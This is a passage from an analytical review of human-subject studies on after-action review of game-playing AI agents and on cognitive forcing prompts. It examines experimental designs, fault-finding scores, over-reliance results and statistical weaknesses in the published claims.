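Both studies used Tug-of-War, in which the agent has a very large number of options. Buildings that produce marines cost 50 minerals (the game's currency), those that produce banelings cost 75, and those that produce immortals cost 200. Each round, a player receives 100 minerals, plus 75 for each of up to three pylons, and can build in only one lane. Buildings are permanent, so five marine buildings send out five marines every round. Ignoring pylons, a player with 400 minerals has 81 possible purchases, including buying nothing. Two such players can produce 6,561 combinations in one round, and about 43 million over two rounds if they have the same amount to spend in the second.

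The agent uses one neural network to rank purchases, another to predict the next state and a third to value positions. It chooses a purchase by minimax search, looking two rounds ahead and then working backwards from its estimated chances of winning. It assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the agent, and chooses the purchase with the best worst case.

In the first study, participants saw part of the search as a tree on paper. The current state was at the top, with the agent's four best options below it. The next layers showed the opponent's four strongest replies to the best option, and then the state the agent predicted. The tree repeated these layers for the next round.

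In the tree for round 22, the agent estimated its chances of winning with each of its four options at 16%, 11%, 8% and 8%. The opponent's replies to the best option would leave the agent with a 16%, 50%, 53% or 65% chance, and the search valued the option at 16% because it assumed the most damaging reply. In the real game, both players buy at the same time, so the opponent cannot tailor its purchase to the agent's. The 16% is therefore a cautious estimate. It is based on the worst reply the agent found, which is not necessarily the most likely one, and this matters when people compare the tree with what the opponent actually did.

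### One decision through the inner loop

In an invented example, Carla is reviewing a game in which the agent has mostly marines in the top lane and its opponent has just bought its first banelings there. The facilitator asks what should happen in the next three rounds. Carla says the agent should buy immortals, because more banelings are coming. She then watches the replay and reports that the agent bought more marines, banelings destroyed them, and the top base lost half its health.

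The facilitator asks Carla why the agent chose marines. She guesses that it was saving money, since immortals cost four times as much, and writes "marines into banelings" on her card as something bad. She then sees the tree, which shows that the agent could afford immortals and considered them. It rated marines higher because it judged that the opponent's most damaging reply would be immortals, which marines beat. The agent chose marines because it underestimated the threat from banelings, not to save money.

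In step 6, Carla says that she would not let the agent make this decision, or others like it when an opponent is switching to banelings. She would change how it values positions in which its marines face banelings. She could see in the replay that the purchase was a failure, but she needed the tree to find the fault behind it, which was that the agent had misjudged the threat. Because she had already committed to a guess, she also noticed that the tree contradicted it.

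### Eleven people thinking aloud

Mai and colleagues first tried the review with 11 Oregon State students who had taken no courses in AI. They recruited people familiar with real-time strategy games, though fewer than half had played them for ten hours or more. Each student worked one-on-one with a facilitator and thought aloud.

The game lasted 22 rounds. There was no time to cover every round, so the students stopped at every third round and the last one, eight stops in all. The researchers allowed five to seven minutes for each stop. Dodge and colleagues suggest instead letting assessors pause wherever a decision seems important.

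Many of the students said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical, and one said they "directed me towards what I should be paying attention to". Only one found the review unhelpful, saying that experience with similar games was enough to understand the agent. Some complained of repetition or felt they could remember events without notes, while another liked being able to look back at the cards. The students gave these opinions at the end of sessions led by a researcher, so some may have been more favourable out of politeness.

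The researchers also sorted 750 of the students' remarks by the kind of information they contained, using categories from earlier work by Lim and Dey on what people want to know about intelligent systems. The most common kinds differed from question to question:

| Question | Most common kinds of remark |
|---|---|
| What should happen next? | What could happen (58%), the information the agent had (20%) |
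| What happened? | What the agent did (40%), the information it had (28%) |
| Why did the rounds go as they did? | Reasons for an action (24%), how the agent works (24%), what it did (23%) |
| Why did the agent do what it did? (with the tree) | The information it had (30%), reasons for an action (28%), what it did (18%) |
| What would you change? | How to get a different result (49%), the information the agent had (33%) |

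Mai and colleagues consider this variety a strength of the review, because looking at a problem from several angles can help people solve it. But much of the variety comes from the wording of the questions. People asked about changes will naturally talk about changes, and Dodge and colleagues acknowledge several such matches between question and answer.

Before the students saw the tree, 24% of their remarks about causes concerned how the agent works in general. Afterwards, that share fell to 14%, while the share about the information available to the agent rose from 18% to 30%. The tree may have drawn attention to the case at hand and away from how the agent works in general, but the two questions were also worded differently.

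Only 10 of the 750 remarks were judgements. The analysis left out the answers to the questions about delegation, where most judgements would have been. The published results also omit the number of students who would have let the agent play for them.

Another analysis used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to classify learning, from remembering facts (level 1) to creating new ideas (level 6). All 11 students reached level 5, evaluating, at least once, and all but one reached level 6. However, a student could reach level 6 just by recommending a change to the agent's play, such as saving a few minerals each round, and step 6 of the review asked for recommendations. The researchers did not score whether the advice was good. Dodge and colleagues concede that they learned little from their studies about how accurate or useful people's mental models were.

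Seven students liked the tree's size, three wanted a larger tree and one wanted a smaller one. One student asked to see the agent's worst option as well as its best. Two were particularly critical of the agent's estimates, and the researchers connect this with the students' experience of strategy games. Others wanted to know where the estimates came from. The tree showed how the agent used its estimates of future positions to reach a decision, but not how its neural network produced those estimates.

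Several students also inferred goals or plans that the tree did not show. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the opponent's bottom base, and another believed it had followed a plan since the start of the game. The tree could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. The review may encourage this mistake, since people who have to say why an agent did something may invent a purpose when they can't find one.

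### Twenty-two people and two versions of the tree

For the second study, Dodge and colleagues turned the tree into interactive software and randomly assigned 22 students to two versions of it. The model-based version showed the agent's five best purchases, the opponent's strongest reply to each and the states the agent predicted. Students could also open further branches. The model-free version showed only the agent's own options and their values, which is all an agent without a model of the world could offer.

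The researchers used the same model-based agent for both versions and pruned the tree for one group. The advantage was that everyone watched the same decisions, but the values in the pruned tree still came from a search two rounds deep. A real model-free agent might have produced different values and played differently, so the study compares two amounts of information about one agent.

The students reviewed seven rounds that had a large effect on the game, which the agent won in round 37. For each round, they had four minutes to write down a prediction. After the replay, they had two minutes to study the explanation and four more to answer questions. The researchers kept only the question about changes in step 6, so students no longer said during the inner loop whether they would let the agent decide.

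To compare the groups, the researchers counted statements about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the explanation, leaving out those based only on the game or on guesswork:

| Type of statement | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reports what the explanation shows | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report: identifies a flaw, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
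| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people in the model-based group made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of 11 in the model-free group. The groups were too small for firm statistical conclusions. If the two versions were equally useful, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The totals exaggerate the difference in understanding, because nearly half of the model-based group's statements only described what was on the screen, and that group's screen showed more. Without such statements, the counts are 25 for the model-based group and 13 for the other. A few talkative people could account for much of the remaining gap.

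The content of the bug reports is better evidence that the fuller tree helped. In all four reports from the model-free group, students disagreed with the agent's strategy. Some asked, for example, why it had left money unspent in round 36, although it won the game a round later. In the model-based group, some students found errors in the agent's expectations. One noticed that it had strengthened the bottom lane against an expected attack, but the attack came at the top, and that it kept making the same assumption.

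Dodge and colleagues call this falsification, because the tree contains predictions that the replay can contradict. A single wrong prediction is weak evidence of a fault, because the tree shows the opponent's most damaging reply, and the agent may only have been cautious if the opponent does something else. A repeated error in one direction, like the one this student found, is more convincing. The researchers did not check the reports against a list of the agent's faults, so the study cannot show how many reports were correct or how many faults everyone missed.

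Students left much of the interactive tree unused. Of the 21 students with usable screen recordings, 10 only panned and zoomed, so they saw only what the researchers had chosen to show first. The five model-based students who explored further opened 50 additional futures in total.

Fifteen students also completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Those with the fuller tree reported lower mental demand than those with the pruned one (a median of 11 against 14.5) and less effort (13 against 15.5), but more frustration (9 against 3). Perhaps students with the pruned tree had to work out the agent's reasons themselves, while those with the fuller tree had less to work out but found it awkward to use. Students complained that the shapes were hard to remember and the boxes too far apart. With so few responses, the differences could also be due to chance.

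All 33 students in the two studies used the review, so neither study can show that it helps. The students might have understood the agent just as well with the tree alone, or with any other task that made them spend several minutes on each decision. In their overview of the project, Dodge and colleagues say the comparison of the two trees convinced them that people needed a procedure, but participants in that study were already answering the AAR/AI questions. They also credit asking people to predict each decision before seeing it, but acknowledge that they did not test its effect separately. The group's next experiment tested whether the review makes a difference by including people who had the same agent and tree without the full set of questions.

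## Guided review compared with a plain question about what happened

Khanna and colleagues made this comparison with 65 people, who all studied the same agent, game and explanations. The researchers used a coin flip to assign 33 of them to the guided review and 32 to a comparison group that only had to say what the agent had done. They then scored how many of the agent's faults each person found.

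### Two versions of the same session

All participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a course in AI. Their median age was 24, and about a third were not students. Because of the pandemic, they took part from home over Zoom. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes how the team kept some control over these sessions, which had two participants on average and never more than seven. The tutorial included quick questions to check that people were paying attention, such as how many objects they could see on the left of the screen. During the task, a live dashboard showed the researcher whether anyone had stopped working. Noisy children and poor internet connections could still have distracted people, but probably to a similar extent in both groups. Such random disturbances usually make a real difference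 harder to detect.

The tutorial lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The researcher told participants that the agent would lose and that their main task was to find "problems" in what it did. They then watched a speeded-up replay, which paused at round 8 and again at round 15. The two groups did the following at each pause:

| Stage | Guided group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's move | Predict which lane it will build in and what it will buy | The same |
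| After the move | Say what the agent did, why, and what they would change | Say what the agent did |
| With the explanation, for each problem | Mark and rate the problem, label it if they wish, and say what is wrong, why it happened and what should change | Mark, rate and describe the problem |
| Order of work | Finish one row of the explanation before starting another | Any order |
| Time allowed | 10 to 40 minutes | The same |

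The comparison group also had parts of the guided review, because the tutorial covered the review's first two steps and everyone predicted the agent's moves. The experiment therefore measures what the other parts add. It cannot show whether predicting first is useful, and it may understate the benefit of the whole procedure.

The explanation was a version of the look-ahead tree with five rows, one for each of five purchases the agent had considered: the two it rated highest, one from the middle of its ranking, and the two it rated lowest. Each row showed two rounds of predicted states, then the agent's estimated chance of winning. Coloured bars split this estimate between the eight ways a game can end, since any of the four bases can be the first to fall or the weakest after forty rounds. People could zoom in or collapse parts of the tree but could not open branches the researchers had removed,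 so both groups had the same material to search.

### The ten faults

The agent made many mistakes on its own. For example, it sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which is impossible in this game. The researchers wrote scripts to find such errors, checked the results by hand and chose ten, five for each pause. People in pilot sessions had rarely noticed the subtler errors, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten by changing numbers in the tree.

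Half of the faults were in the part of the agent that predicts the next state. In one, the opponent has just put up its first building for producing immortals. Each building produces one unit per round, but the agent predicts two immortals in the next state.

The other half were in the part that estimates the chance of winning. In one case, two branches of the tree are almost identical, except that the agent buys one marine building in the first and two in the second. The agent estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% in the first branch and 0.1% in the second, though one more marine building could hardly make that much difference.

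People could find faults like these without judging the agent's strategy, by checking the tree against the rules of the game or comparing one branch with another.

### How the researchers scored reports

Each fault was worth two points. A person earned one for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the fault correctly, or half a point for a partly correct description. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the data, with 80.6% agreement, and divided the rest between them. They calculated each person's scores as follows:

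recall = points earned ÷ (2 × 10 faults)

precision = points earned ÷ (2 × number of reports)

Suppose Carla files 12 reports. In one, she marks the impossible immortals and describes the error fully, for 2 points. In another, she marks the reversed chances of winning but describes the error only in part, for 1.5. In a third, she marks the place of a real fault but complains about something else, for 1. Her other nine reports match nothing. She earns 4.5 points in total, so her recall is 4.5/20, or 22.5%, and her precision is 4.5/24, or about 19%. Reporting the immortals a second time would have earned her no extra points and would have lowered her precision.

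### More reports and more faults

Carla's invented scores are close to the guided group's averages:

| Average per person | Guided | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | < .0001 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | < .0001 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | .046 |
| Recall, next-state faults | 25.8% | 8.6% | < .001 |
| Recall, chance-of-winning faults | 20.8% | 7.5% | .0035 |
| Precision, next-state faults | 12.2% | 7.8% | .12 |
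| Precision, chance-of-winning faults | 10.0% | 6.8% | .24 |

Guided participants earned credit equivalent to finding about 2.3 of the ten faults, against 0.8 in the comparison group. The difference of 1.5 faults is large relative to the spread of scores (a standardised effect of 1.12) and very unlikely to be due to chance. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.2 faults.

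But even with guidance, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short for the task. People also had a lot to look for. Rachum and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and others in which an explanation raised the share of non-experts who identified a flaw in a Space Invaders agent from 57% to 90%. That agent's only flaw was that it couldn't see its own ship's position.

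The evidence on precision is weaker. The standardised effect was 0.51, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 12.5 percentage points, so the true improvement could be negligible. Correcting for just two measures, recall and precision, would have lowered the usual significance threshold from .05 to .025, and the result for precision would not have been significant.

Guided participants found more faults mainly because they filed more reports. Taken together, the guided group's reports earned 18% of the available points, and the comparison group's earned 13%. If the comparison group had filed as many reports as the guided group at its own 13% success rate, it would have found about 1.7 faults per person, closing more than half of the gap. But guided participants were not reporting indiscriminately, since that would have lowered their precision. Their additional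 6.9 reports per person yielded about 1.5 additional faults, a success rate of 22%.

The guided group also filed more reports that earned nothing, the equivalent of about 11 per person compared with 5.5. It is unclear whether these were false alarms. Dikkala and colleagues told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", and say they wanted people to judge the agent by their own standards, but they scored the reports against a fixed list. A participant who followed the instructions and reported a sensible objection to the agent's strategy would therefore have scored lower on precision.

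The review significantly improved recall for both types of fault. Precision improved overall and was also higher for each type, but the differences by type were not significant. Dividing the faults into two sets of five makes a modest difference harder to detect, so precision may still have improved for both types. The paper's list of faults also seems to swap the types of two of them. It classes a prediction of an immortal with no building to produce it as an error in the chance of winning, and a wrong chance of winning as an error in the next state. If the researchers used the same labels in their analysis, the results for each type include one fault that belongs to the other.

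### Why "six times as likely" is misleading

According to the paper's abstract, guided participants were "almost six times as likely" as the others to find any particular fault. This comes from an odds ratio of 5.889, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If half of one group and 15% of another found a fault, the odds ratio would be 5.7, but people in the first group would be only 3.3 times as likely to find it.

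In the experiment, average recall was 2.9 times as high with guidance, and the odds ratio calculated from the two averages is only 3.5. The paper doesn't explain exactly how the researchers arrived at 5.889, but it may be an average of the odds ratios they calculated for each fault. Such an average would depend heavily on the faults that few people in the comparison group found. For example, if 8 of the 33 guided participants and 2 of the 32 others found a fault, the odds ratio would be 4.8, but if only 1 of the others found it, the ratio would be 9.9. The researchers could not calculate a ratio for one fault because nobody in the comparison group found it.

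"About three times as many faults" is a better summary. For each of the ten faults, the share of people who found it was higher in the guided group.

### Which part of the review helped?

Khanna and colleagues write that the groups differed only in whether they had AAR/AI. That is accurate if AAR/AI means everything in the guided group's version of the session, which included extra questions, a box for labels and a rule about finishing each row. The guided group also spent more time. The experiment tested all of this together, so it does not show that asking "why" and "what should change" caused the gain.

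The rule about rows may have had a large effect. The tree had five rows at each pause, or ten in total. Every guided participant filed at least nine reports, while at least three-quarters of the comparison group filed eight or fewer. Guided participants also used labels such as "no problem" and "n/a" 70 times to record that they had found nothing wrong. The interface therefore seems to have led people to write something about almost every row, while the comparison group could skip rows or stop early. If the total includes those 70 entries, the guided group made about 11.1 reports of problems per person rather than 13.2, and its precision was higher than the published figure.

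The researchers consider systematic searching a strength of guided review. They had noticed it in earlier sessions and added labels partly to encourage it further, citing research on how security screeners search for threats. That is a reasonable design, but a checklist that told people to examine every row might have the same benefit without any questions about causes or changes.

There are reasons to doubt that the extra questions were the main help in finding problems. People marked each problem in the tree before answering the questions about it, so their answers could not have helped them notice that problem, although the habit of answering might have changed how they looked for the next one. One participant, who scored 12 of the 20 points, compared two predicted states and noticed that the agent expected three more marines to be alive although the situation had not changed. Asked why,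 the participant wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction".

The questions may also have affected the scoring. Guided participants described each problem in several boxes, while the others had one box, so the guided group's reports gave the scorers more text in which to find a correct description. The format would also have made it easy to tell which group a report came from. The points for location were less likely to be affected, but the paper does not report them separately.

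Guided participants spent significantly longer on the task at both pauses (p = .025 and p = .013). The paper does not report how many minutes longer, but the test statistics imply standardised differences of about 0.6. Longer searches could explain part of the gain, but everyone was allowed up to 40 minutes per pause, so people in the comparison group who stopped early generally did so by choice. If guided review works by persuading people to keep looking, that is still a benefit, though simply asking them to keep looking might work as well.

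Khanna and colleagues had expected the guided review to increase workload as well, since people in the tank study had given better descriptions but with greater mental effort. None of the five NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the groups (p from .13 to .88). But 14 people did not complete the questionnaire, 8 of them in the guided group. With 51 responses, the researchers had a good chance of detecting only large differences (standardised effects of about 0.8 or more). They call for further studies of whether the review adds to people's workload, and whether any added effort goes into closer scrutiny or is wasted.

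### The effect of labelling faults

The researchers also examined whether labels helped people see patterns across individual faults. Guided participants could write anything in the label box. Their most common labels used concepts from the game, such as "nexus health" (a nexus is a base), or from AI, such as "bad prediction", with more than 120 of each. Other labels only grouped reports ("problem2"), gave a location ("first row") or were written to pass the time ("bored").

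Three kinds of label went with higher scores:

| Kind of label | Example | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| AI concepts | "overconfidence top lane" | 0.54 |
| Counting and calculation | "battlefield counting issues" | 0.50 |
| Game concepts | "unit disappear" | 0.46 |

The other kinds had small negative correlations with the score. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people who used the three successful kinds were explaining the faults to themselves in more general terms, which helped them find more faults. Some participants seemed to be checking the agent's arithmetic. One reported, under the label "number", that the marines added up to nine while the game area showed only six. Another counted the losses on each side of a predicted battle and concluded that they did not fit a fair fight.

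These correlations do not show that labelling improves performance. Someone who has understood a fault can give it a meaningful name, while someone who is lost is more likely to write "can't understand", so the label may be a result of success. People who filed more reports also had more opportunities to use each kind of label and to earn points. With only 33 people, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.74.

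The comparison group had no label box, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of labels from that of the other parts of the review. The researchers hypothesize that labels contributed to the gain. They could test this by giving half of a new guided group the review with the box and the other half the same review without it.

### Searching an agent known to be faulty

Participants knew from the start that the agent would lose and that they should look for problems, whereas a test pilot or a caregiver usually has to find out whether there is a problem. The guided group's question about what to change also implies that something needs changing. This may be useful when an agent makes many errors, but it could encourage people to invent faults in an agent that works well. The experiment could not check this because it did not include an agent that worked well.

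Khanna and colleagues left "problem" undefined to avoid influencing participants' judgements, and let them mark a report as "definitely" or "maybe" a problem. They acknowledge that a definition would probably have changed the success rates. Both groups had the same freedom, so the lack of a definition does not explain why one did better.

The researchers say they exaggerated the faults because otherwise hardly anyone in either group might have found any, and this floor effect would have hidden any benefit of the review. Both groups saw the same altered numbers, and the researchers found no pattern linking the results to how much they had exaggerated a fault.

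This justifies comparing the groups, but not applying the result to ordinary faults. An alteration could make a fault very conspicuous. In one case, the agent had four buildings producing marines in a lane but expected 21 marines there. A systematic search works well for errors that are obvious once someone looks at them, but it may help less with errors that people can look at without recognising. The only unaltered fault was a missing marine in one of three branches that should have matched. Some guided participants found it and nobody in the comparison group did, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single fault.

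The exaggerated faults may still have been realistic. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, a later paper by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues on scaling up the review, describes a scenario based on what the team found in its trained agent. At one point in a game, the agent estimates its chance of winning at 98.7% with one purchase and 0.5% with another that differs by a single marine. These estimates are almost as extreme as the reversed estimate in the experiment.

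The researchers also chose where people should look. They picked two decisions that contained known faults and cut the tree down to a part that included the evidence for every fault. They accept that this made the task less realistic, but argue that if people had explored a huge tree freely, they would all have seen different explanations, making a statistical comparison impractical. Tabatabai and colleagues point out that in real use an agent makes many decisions, and a person must first work out which ones to examine. Their redesigned tool therefore starts with charts of the whole game. A user might notice a sudden fall in a base's health, trace it back to an earlier purchase and only then open the tree. They illustrate this with an imaginary user and do not test it in an experiment.

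### Finding faults is not the same as predicting

The main results cover only how well people found errors in the agent's reasoning. They do not show whether guided participants became better at predicting the agent. Before each of the two moves, every participant predicted which lane the agent would build in and whether it would buy marines, banelings, immortals or a pylon. The researchers included these questions to make people think actively about the agent's reasoning. The paper's appendices reproduce the questions but do not report how accurate the predictions were.

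People made their second prediction, at round 15, after reviewing the explanation for round 8. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on that prediction might have shown whether the guided review had taught people something they could apply to a new decision. But each person made only one such prediction, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

Participants were also not asked whether they would let the agent play for them, even though the review is meant to help users make that decision. Finding more faults should help, but some faults matter more than others. One of the ten faults was in the row for the lowest-rated purchase on display, where the agent estimated a 23% chance of winning from a position it had already lost. That error shows that the agent's estimates are unreliable, but it probably didn't affect what the agent bought. A person deciding when to take over needs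 to know which errors lead to bad decisions and in what situations they are likely to recur.

### Later studies of the same method

AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) quotes Alan Fern, one of the researchers, as saying that the result persuaded the project's funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, to extend the funding by a year. The article also says that people who used the review found faults "with greater consistency". In absolute terms, though, recall varied more in the guided group, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points against 10.5 in the comparison group, partly because so many of the comparison group's scores were close to zero.

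No published study appears to have repeated the comparison. The same researchers have used the review again, but without an unguided group. In an experiment reported in Dodge's *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (2022), ten people ranked six agents that played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. They ranked the agents well overall, but all ten followed a form of the review, so it may not have contributed to their success. In the board-game study with 86 people, Koujalgi and colleagues asked only two of the review's questions, to avoid tiring people. These were about what had happened and what in the explanation helped them understand why. The study compared displays, and everyone answered the same two questions, so it cannot show whether the questions helped. Rachum and colleagues (August 2026) cite the review as an example of a structured way to question an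 agent, but their survey of related work mentions no new test of it against unguided use.

The case for this particular review therefore depends on one experiment, which the team that designed the review ran with one agent and two decisions. Dodge also asks whether the method is rigorous enough for investigations of catastrophic failures, which may take many hours, and whether it could be quick enough to use while an agent is acting. Participants in the experiment had up to 40 minutes for each decision, far longer than a pilot would have in flight.

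## Other tests of structured review and of prompts to think first

Other groups have built reviews similar to AAR/AI for people who work with robots and game-playing agents. In other settings, researchers have tested one part of the review, which is making people think before they see an AI system's answer or explanation.

### Reviewing a mission with two robots

Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, asked 66 people to supervise two simulated robot vehicles on a search mission. The vehicles drove themselves but stopped at some obstacles and needed the person to take over driving. They also flagged possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the person had to correct the mistakes. In between, people counted objects in unrelated pictures, which was meant to distract them.

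Everyone completed one mission, reviewed four moments from it with an experimenter, and then did a second mission on a new map. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three review formats. The first was a replay with a "virtual spectator interface", which used colours to show hazards and whether a vehicle was driving itself, slowing down, stopped or under human control. It also showed the person's steering and braking. The second was an ordinary screen recording, and the third was a spoken description.

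The performance score combined the time lost to interventions with the number of correct decisions about targets. The published formula adds the two, even though losing more time is worse and making more correct decisions is better. The paper does not explain how the researchers put them on one scale. To measure situation awareness, the researchers paused each mission five times and asked three questions about each vehicle, covering what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The maximum score was 30.

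Across all three formats, average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 (p < .001) and situation awareness from 22 to 24 (p = .05). The formats did not differ significantly:

| Average improvement | Spectator view | Screen recording | Description | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 24% | 16% | 20% | .37 |
| Situation awareness | 19% | 9.7% | 20% | .64 |

This null result rules out very little. With about 22 people per format, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the best and worst formats were roughly 0.85 to 1 standard deviations apart. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 21 percentage points for the spectator view's advantage over the recording in performance, so the spectator view may have been anywhere from slightly worse than the recording to good enough to more than double the improvement.

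Dallas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the spectator view helps people who start with poor situation awareness. Among the 28 people who scored below average on the first mission, awareness improved by 72% with the spectator view, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description. Each format had about nine of these people, and the overall difference between formats was not significant (p = .10).

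As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment cannot show that the reviews helped, because everyone had one and people may simply have improved with practice. The experimenter also told everyone what they should have done at each of the four moments, whereas AAR/AI asks people to work that out. The study therefore compares three ways of presenting feedback and does not test the effect of asking set questions.

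### Two review tools without user tests

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for reviewing a game of Minecraft in which a person and an AI agent build a house together. The tool plays videos of both players' views in sync, above a timeline that marks the agent's decision points. The person can use a chat window to ask GPT-4 about anything the agent did. With each question, GPT-4 receives a description of the mission and the agent's decision rules, a log of events, and the point the video has reached, but not the videos themselves.

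The agent follows a decision tree with five phases, which depend on how much of the house is finished. Suppose it keeps chopping wood when its human partner already has enough for the whole house. The partner can ask which phase the agent was in at that moment and use the answer to plan for the next game.

Unlike in AAR/AI, the person here asks the questions instead of answering them. This is more flexible, but the user has to notice what needs explaining and the language model has to explain it correctly. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. They report no test of their tool's accuracy or its effect on users. They only outline a future experiment, in which people would build three houses with or without the tool and try to detect errors that the researchers had introduced into the agent's perception, decisions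 or actions.

The Oregon State team's 2021 tool starts from charts of the whole game and keeps AAR/AI's set questions. Tabatabai and colleagues added a question about when something important happened. The user answers it before predicting and describing the agent's decision at that point. A summary of each round compares the agent's forecast with what the opponent did. In the example, the agent expected the opponent to buy a single immortal, but the opponent bought nine marines. The agent then strengthened the other lane. The team did not test this tool on users either.

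### Why thinking first might help

These reviews and the prompts below are based on the idea that people learn by explaining things to themselves and by guessing outcomes in advance. When people explain something to themselves, they have to connect it with what they already know, so they may notice a gap or contradiction that they would miss if they only read about it. When they guess in advance, they can compare the guess with the outcome and, if they were wrong, know which part of their mental model to question.

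Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a related account based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, habitual thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Checking every explanation takes effort, so people rely on a general impression of the AI's competence when deciding whether to follow its advice. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Medical examples include checklists, compulsory pauses and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

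People may not enjoy the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active teaching but preferred passive lessons and believed those lessons had taught them more.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing with 199 people recruited online. Each question showed a meal, and people had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

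In two conditions, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one case with a warning when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing conditions, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. A sixth condition had no AI. The table groups the conditions and shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace:

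| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, meaning that people followed wrong advice less often. But when the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that success on questions with good advice fell from about 72% to 67%, which would have cancelled most of the gain on questions with wrong advice. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

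The study provides weaker evidence than its abstract suggests that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but average trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly. The claimed trade-off between good ratings and less over-reliance is based mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. That would probably be true of any design, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

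The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the increase among high scorers was significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The evidence that forcing mainly benefits people who like thinking is therefore mixed. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate explanations.

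Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task is itself a strong form of forcing, because people have to pay attention to the AI to predict what it will do. The explanations tested in the experiments with game-playing agents might therefore help less in ordinary use, when nobody asks for a prediction.

Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested withholding part of an explanation to make people think, in one experiment on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and another on correcting short texts (210 people). Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations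 reduced it more.

Perhaps the full explanations made the answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If ease of checking is what matters, a prompt to think will not help much when people have no practical way to check the answer.

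### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied prompts for people reviewing multi-step plans. Their 214 participants saw plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

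Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed when planning it. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error. The two questions resemble AAR/AI's questions about why something happened and what should change.

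People who considered assumptions were the least likely to accept faulty work, and people who answered the what-if question were the most likely. Only these two groups differed significantly from each other in over-reliance (p = .008). Neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so this comparison does not establish the abstract's claim that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance.

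A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw results, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without a prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Faulty plans were also easier to judge than sound ones in the adjusted analysis, the reverse of the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the model was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions question did help, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

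Even then, the benefit might come from the answers people were shown rather than from thinking harder. The what-if question used a general template, whereas the assumptions question offered multiple-choice answers that GPT-4o had written for each step of the plan. Some of those answers may have drawn attention to a problem that people would not have found by themselves.

Participants rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either alone, but their feedback was not significantly more accurate with both questions than with no prompt. The assumptions question did not noticeably add to the workload, and people found it less mentally demanding than answering both.

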